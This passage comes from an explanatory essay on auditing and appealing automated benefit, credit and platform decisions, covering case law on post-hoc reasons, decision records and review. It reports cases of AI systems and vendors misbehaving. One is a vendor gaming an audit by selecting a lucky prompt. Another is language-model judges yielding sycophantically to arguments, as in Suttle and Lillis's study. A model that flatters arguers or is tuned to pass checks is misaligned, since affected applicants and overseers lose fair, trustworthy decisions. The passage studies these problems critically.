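Chou and colleagues studied decisions, but the same trick would work for explanations and take less effort, because a vendor only has to try different prompts. Suppose a vendor tests 20 prompts on 100 separate pairs each, and every prompt has a true mismatch rate of 2%. There is a 94% chance that at least one prompt will show no mismatches. The vendor could give the auditor that prompt and its test results, though it is no better than the other 19.

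An auditor can keep the vendor from tuning the system to the final test by running it only once, on cases the vendor has never seen. Chou and colleagues also recommend that companies keep dated versions of their models, so that a disputed decision can be checked against the version that made it. If the agency reruns stored cases after every change, it should keep some of them secret, or the vendor may end up tuning the system to them.

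### Who is allowed to audit?

An outside auditor who sends false applications to a benefits office or a lender could be committing fraud. To avoid this, a paired-case test usually needs a test copy of the system, which requires either the organization's cooperation or the legal power to demand a copy.

Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards on statistical models, and 11 court rulings, in fields from credit scoring to forensic DNA. The rules in every field require some documentation. In most fields, regulators or courts may ask to test the model and request or order the release of its data or code. No field requires developers to register a plan in advance.

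The position in the areas covered here is roughly as follows:

| Who | What they can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agency, lender or platform | Everything it has kept | It need not publish the result |
| State and federal reviewers of food assistance | Files and notices in a sample of refused or ended cases | They judge each file separately |
| The yearly auditor of a very large platform | Internal processes and notices | The platform chooses the auditor |
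| Researchers approved under the Digital Services Act | Data from very large platforms | Only for research on certain risks to society |
| A European court or data protection authority | Material behind a disputed explanation | The dispute usually concerns one person |
| The person affected | Their own letter and data | Nobody else's |

Food-assistance reviews offer the strongest basis for this test. *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) requires each state to submit its sampling plan for federal approval and to keep its sampling procedures open to federal review. Auditors could add a comparison of matched files without any new access to people's records.

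Platform audits are a much weaker test of consistency. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) concluded that X had complied with Article 17, the duty to give people a statement of reasons. The auditors judged the templates against a benchmark that X had provided and checked that a notice sent to a user contained the required elements. The report does not describe any comparison of the statements that two people received for similar posts. A team including Branislav Pecher and Ivan Srba (2026) examined several of these audits and wrote that little was known about how well they work.

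The choice of auditor is also a weakness. X replaced its auditor FTI Consulting, which had been relatively critical, with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). BDO's overall opinion was still negative, but only because BDO couldn't assess ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating.

People who have received letters can do a small audit without any of these powers. For example, a welfare-rights office that helps hundreds of applicants could ask them for copies, match applicants by household size, income and documents, and compare the reasons in their letters. The sample would overrepresent people who sought help and would rarely be large enough to measure a gap of a few percentage points. But it could show that two people with the same facts got different reasons, and a lawyer or regulator could use that evidence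 to request the files.

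## What does an appeal need?

Suppose an agency sends Ben a letter refusing him food assistance because he didn't send proof of rent. He appeals, and he can show that he did send it. The agency rechecks his file and replies that he earned too much anyway. That is true, but it isn't the reason he was given. Whether the agency can rely on the new reason depends on who is reviewing the decision and when the agency adopted that reason.

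### Can an agency change its reasons later?

In an American court, an agency mostly can't defend a decision with reasons it didn't rely on when it made the decision. In *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds that the record shows the agency acted on. The Securities and Exchange Commission might have made findings that would have justified its order, but the Court couldn't uphold the order on that basis because the commission hadn't made them.

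An agency that loses in this way can decide again. When the same case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1947, the agency had reached the same result for different reasons, and this time it won.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between explaining a decision's original reasons and adding new ones. In 2017 the department ended a program that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. The only reason it gave was that the program was illegal. Nine months later, after three courts had found flaws in that explanation, a new secretary defended the decision with policy reasons as well. The department could have explained its original reasoning more fully, or made a new decision with new reasons. The secretary had chosen to explain the old decision, so the Court did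 not consider the new reasons.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the rule lets people respond in time to the reasons an agency acted on, makes it less likely that those reasons were chosen just because they help in litigation, and spares everyone from having to answer reasons that keep changing. One justice objected that the rule restricts only what lawyers may argue, not what agencies may say. The majority answered that the problem is the timing of the reasons, whoever gives them.

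If Ben got to court, then, the agency couldn't use his income to defend its original refusal, but it could make a new decision refusing him for that reason. He still wouldn't get the benefit, but he would finally learn that his income was the obstacle and could dispute it.

The rule limits what an agency can argue in court. A reviewer inside the agency can often decide the whole case afresh, and may properly notice a ground that was not in the first letter. The reviewer should then tell Ben that the ground is new and give him time to answer it.

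### English and European limits

English courts are more flexible. In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal held that when the stated reasons are plainly flawed, evidence of significantly different reasons should save the decision only in very exceptional cases. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a later case in which a council had approved 25 houses although the policy allowed about 12. In its formal reasons, the council wrongly treated the plan as complying with the policy. It produced evidence that everyone on the committee had known about the conflict, but the Court of Appeal preferred the official record.

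The Upper Tribunal's *R (Ellis) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2020) lists four situations in which an authority may rely on reasons it gives after a challenge:

- they clarify reasons it has already given;
- they amount to a fresh decision;
- they deal with material that the decision-maker didn't have the first time;
- the authority admits that the first decision was flawed and makes a new one with the same result.

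A person may gain little from winning the argument about timing, as Michael Ellis's case shows. Under the Home Office's policy, someone in his position would normally get permanent permission to stay in Britain after six years. The Home Office gave him three more years instead, without saying why. Eight months later, after the tribunal had allowed his claim to go ahead, it sent a second letter that cited his criminal convictions. The tribunal refused to treat this letter as the reasons for the first decision, which it found unlawful. But it accepted the letter as a new, lawful decision, and because the outcome would very probably have been the same, a statute required it to dismiss his claim.

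The EU's own institutions face a stricter rule. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court of Justice held that an institution must in principle send its reasons with the decision, and can't correct a failure to do so by giving them in court. For benefits decisions, the rules vary by country. German law, for example, lets an agency supply missing reasons as late as the last court hearing on the facts.

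### Why asking the model again doesn't help

A reviewer who has Ben's letter might paste his file into the agency's language model and ask why it refused him. The model will produce a fluent answer, but it will be new text generated from a new prompt. If the answer mentions his income, nobody can tell whether income affected the original decision.

The High Court dealt with a human version of this problem in *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art & Design* (2001). A college committee rejected a student's appeal in a letter that ignored her main arguments. Three months later, days after she sued, the head of the college sent a second letter answering them. The committee's chairman, who had been at the meeting, vouched for it. The judge said that once a committee has given its reasons, nobody should assume that further reasons from its chairman are those of the whole committee, because whether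 they are is a question of evidence. A new session with a language model has no memory of the original one, so its explanation is even weaker evidence of the original reasons than the chairman's was.

Rerunning the original prompt on the same version of the model is better, but it only shows how often the model cites each ground. If 80 of 100 reruns cite income, income was probably the ground in Ben's case, but the run that produced his letter may have been like the other 20.

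A model can still reword a ground that the agency stored when it decided. If the rule engine saved a code for income along with the figures $2,000 and $1,700, a model could explain them a year later in simpler language or in Vietnamese. A lender needs to save its list of scored factors at the time of the decision, because running SHAP again might produce a different list, as it did for Alice. If a language model made the decision, the code and text it generated at the time may not reflect how it actually decided, but they at least establish what the agency has to defend.

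### What should the agency keep?

The agency has to save all this at the time of the decision:

- the figures and documents the system used, as copies, because someone may later correct the live record;
- the version of the rules, and the version and settings of the model;
- the full prompt, including anything the software retrieved;
- the reason codes, with the fact behind each one;
- the letter as sent, and the model's draft if someone edited it;
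- the name of whoever approved the letter, and when.

*Record Sufficiency* works out what a record needs from what people do with it. They use it to explain a decision, to see how far they can rely on the result, to work through the decision again, and to challenge it. The paper derives ten questions from these four uses, arguing that a record that leaves any of them unanswered will fail at least one use. Here is how a good record might answer them for the earlier case of the hospital patient who missed a reporting deadline (the details are invented):

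| Question | Answer in the record |
|---|---|
| What did someone claim? | The recipient says a hospital stay excuses her late report |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | Her note doesn't give the dates of the stay |
| What material did the decision-maker use? | Her note and her reporting history |
| Who or what decided? | A named caseworker, using a draft from a named model version |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The good-cause rule; nothing shows that the stay covered June 30 |
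| What was the result, and for how long? | Benefit stopped from August 1 until she reapplies |
| What does the result not establish? | That she was dishonest, or that she earns too much |
| What does it depend on? | The dates remaining unproven |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The deadline check, yes; the caseworker's judgment, no |
| Where and how can she challenge it? | At the appeals office within 90 days, for example with a hospital letter |

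She would know from this record to send proof of the dates, which she would not have known from "You did not report your earnings by June 30."

According to the paper, an ordinary log is enough when an agreed rule settles a matter mechanically. That seems too lax for benefits. Even when an income limit is applied mechanically, the applicant may dispute the income figure, for example by saying that the $2,000 includes a gift he never received.

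### How far can software check a record?

Software can check that a record has every field and that its parts agree, but it can't check that the record is true. In the paper's example, an invented record that falsely described a disputed decision as unanimous passed every automatic check. Only a log kept by someone other than the decision-maker could have exposed it. The paper also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues falsifying records.

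A second invented record accurately describes a wrong decision. A change was made before a medical study started, but a system applied a rule about changes made after the start. The record gives both dates and the rule, so anyone who reads it can find the mistake. An appeal needs this kind of record, which doesn't have to justify the decision to be useful.

The paper checked 25 statements of reasons from the EU's public database, each from a different platform, against the ten questions. All 25 gave the platform and the restriction. One gave the facts behind the decision as "VIDE", French for "empty". Eighteen had no free text explaining why the post or product fell under the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. None included information on whether anyone could repeat the decision.

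None of the 25 statements named a way to appeal, which is less alarming given that the database has no field for this information and the message sent to the user must include it. The sample is small, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. A language model graded them and the paper's author checked its grades, but nobody independent did. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a required field contains nothing useful, though they are good evidence that it can happen.

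### A record of the system

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a record of the AI system to go with the usual record of a government decision. This "Model and System Dossier" would document what the system does, how well it performs for different groups, how the agency monitors it, every change to it, and which officials are responsible.

An agency would also have to announce any update that significantly changed the system's behavior, even if the approval rate stayed the same. For example, a retrained disability model might rely more on medical evidence and less on work history, so applicants would need to send different documents.

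Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had put the system through a proper audit, though challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw. This would help courts that can't evaluate a model themselves, but it could make an appeal harder for someone like Ben, because a system can do well on average and still give him a false reason. He would need the record of his own decision to show that the reason was false. The dossier would become useful once several people reported the same error, since its change log could show whether the errors began with one update.

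### Who should review the decision?

The reviewer should be independent of the system that made the first decision. A caseworker who reads only the model's summary of a file will miss whatever the summary left out, such as a hospital note. It is safer for the reviewer to read the original documents and form a view before seeing the model's explanation. A second model may not be independent either. In Arunkumar's experiment with several valid grounds, different models that cited only one ground often chose the same one.

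The reviewer also needs the power to change the outcome and enough time to use it. The *Fourth Settlement* paper suggests tracking how often officials reject the system's recommendation, and checking whether they approve cases faster than anyone could read them. An official who never rejects a recommendation may be approving cases without reviewing them, or the system may be right. An agency could tell the two apart by occasionally planting a case with a known error.

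Reviewers should be able to see comparable cases too. Ben can't see Ana's file, for good privacy reasons, but a reviewer can. A reviewer who checked the grounds given to other people over the income limit would see that Ben's letter was unusual. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU court likewise left regulators and judges to decide how much of other people's scores a customer may see.

When one appeal exposes an error that affected other people, the agency should reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal. In Arkansas, the software that set hours of home care left out diabetes. If one recipient had won an appeal over this, correcting only that person's hours would not have helped the others with diabetes. An agency with good records could find everyone assessed by the same version of the software, rerun the corrected rule on their saved data, and write to those whose decision,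 or the reason for it, had changed.

Cancelling every decision the system had made would often be the wrong remedy. The *Fourth Settlement* paper points out that this could leave millions of people without a settled decision, many of them unaffected by the error. It suggests that courts send the matter back to the agency while the decisions stay in force, unless the system has systematically denied benefits to eligible people. Finding errors quickly also matters. Federal food-assistance rules require states to restore benefits lost through their own mistakes, but generally for no more than the 12 months before someone reports or discovers the loss.

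### How do platform appeals work in Europe?

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to give users access to a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision. People can also use the system if they reported a post and the platform left it up. The platform must give reasons for its answer and, if the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the process, so software can't handle complaints alone.

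Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, though the body's decision doesn't bind the platform. The process costs users little or nothing, and if they win, the platform pays the body's fees. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 for very complex disputes.

Neither article explicitly stops a platform from defending a removal on a new ground. If a platform told Ana that her e-cigarette advert was for a prohibited product and then argued on appeal that it was a scam, she would have prepared the wrong defense. A dispute body could reasonably hold the platform to its first statement, since one purpose of that statement is to help people appeal. The articles also don't require anyone to reopen similar cases, so Ben's identical advert can stay down even if Ana wins.

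### Can a better argument sway a model?

Agencies may be tempted to let language models decide appeals too. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much such decisions would depend on who wrote the arguments.

One study used 15 real appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Models in 20 set-ups, including three of the four advocates, then acted as judges. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, each from a different advocate. Because each advocate's side was chosen at random, each would have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference.

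It made a difference for every judge. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of cases on average, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63% to 90%. The table shows five of the judges:

| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the order of the sides is reversed | Changes its answer after one opposing argument | Same, but with its first answer in the prompt |
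|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 76% | 23% | 29% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano appears the least persuadable in the first column, probably because it couldn't distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one. Its decisions didn't reflect a stable position, since reversing the order of the sides changed them more than half the time.

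The last two columns come from a test closer to many benefit appeals, where only the applicant argues. The judge first decided from the facts alone, then received one argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11% of the time when the prompt left out its first decision and 55% when the prompt included it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. Two people with the same case and the same appeal letter could therefore get different results if only one office included the original refusal in the prompt.

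The study used deliberately hard cases, so we can learn little from it about simple checks, such as whether $2,000 is above $1,700. It is more relevant to the hospital patient, whose appeal depends on how someone judges her excuse. The judges were mostly models from 2025, and the study didn't compare them with human judges, who may be persuadable too.

### What this means for people without a lawyer

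The study included no human litigants, so any conclusion about people who represent themselves is an inference. But if a polished argument from one chatbot can usually beat a weaker one from another, someone who writes an appeal alone could easily lose to an insurer with professional help.

People can now use AI to write their own appeals, which should narrow that gap but may not close it. In the study, GPT-4o was the weakest advocate and GPT-5.1 the strongest, so a person using an older chatbot against an organization with a newer one would be at a similar disadvantage. The *Fourth Settlement* paper predicts that well-funded parties will get more out of AI, but says ordinary people may still gain more because they start so far behind. It suggests that governments offer their own plain-language tools. An AI-written appeal can contain invented facts, so the applicant needs to check it against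 the letter and their own papers.

A good explanation would also help people appeal. Suttle and Lillis had two copies of GPT-4o argue against each other, with only one given a summary of the arguments from the real case, and did the same with GPT-5.1. For each model, the copy with the summary won more often with all four judges, in 51% to 68% of cases, although only one of the eight differences was statistically significant on its own. A letter that states the rule and the disputed fact gives an applicant, or the applicant's chatbot, some of the same information.

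Advising people on style is harder. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of the arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently did. The models were therefore responding partly to something the graduates didn't value, and an appeal written to impress a person may not persuade a model.

### Why reversal rates don't measure error

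Appeals often succeed, but few people make them. The inspector general of the US health department reported in 2018 that private Medicare insurers had overturned 75% of the refusals that patients and providers appealed in 2014–16, but only about 1% of refusals were appealed. In Social Security disability cases, a second review on paper reverses roughly one refusal in seven, while judges approve about half of the claims that reach a hearing. The European Commission has reported that platforms reversed about 30% of the moderation decisions that users challenged internally. Out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

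It would be a mistake to conclude that three-quarters of the insurers' refusals were wrong, because people don't appeal at random. Suppose two agencies each refuse 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and their reviewers catch every error that reaches them and make none of their own. One sends clear letters and the other sends vague ones (the numbers are invented):

| | Clear letters | Vague letters |
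|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 30 | 10 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 10 | 30 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 75% | 25% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 70 | 90 |

The agency that sends vague letters has the lower reversal rate, but it leaves more mistakes uncorrected. People who get a clear letter can tell whether they have a case, so those who appeal are more often right.

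A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Disability applicants often bring new medical evidence to a hearing, and their health may have worsened since the refusal. Some reviewers are more generous than others.

To measure error, someone has to check a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. The same inspector general did this for one week in 2019 and found that 13% of the advance approval requests that insurers had refused met Medicare's coverage rules. The 13% isn't directly comparable with the 75%, because the years and kinds of refusal differ, but it is a much better guide to how often insurers were wrong.

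If Ben appeals and the reviewer refuses him because of his income, the agency will record that it upheld the decision, although the reason in his letter was false. Even a careful count of outcomes would miss this error, so agencies should record separately whether an appeal changed the decision, the reason for it or only the wording of the letter.
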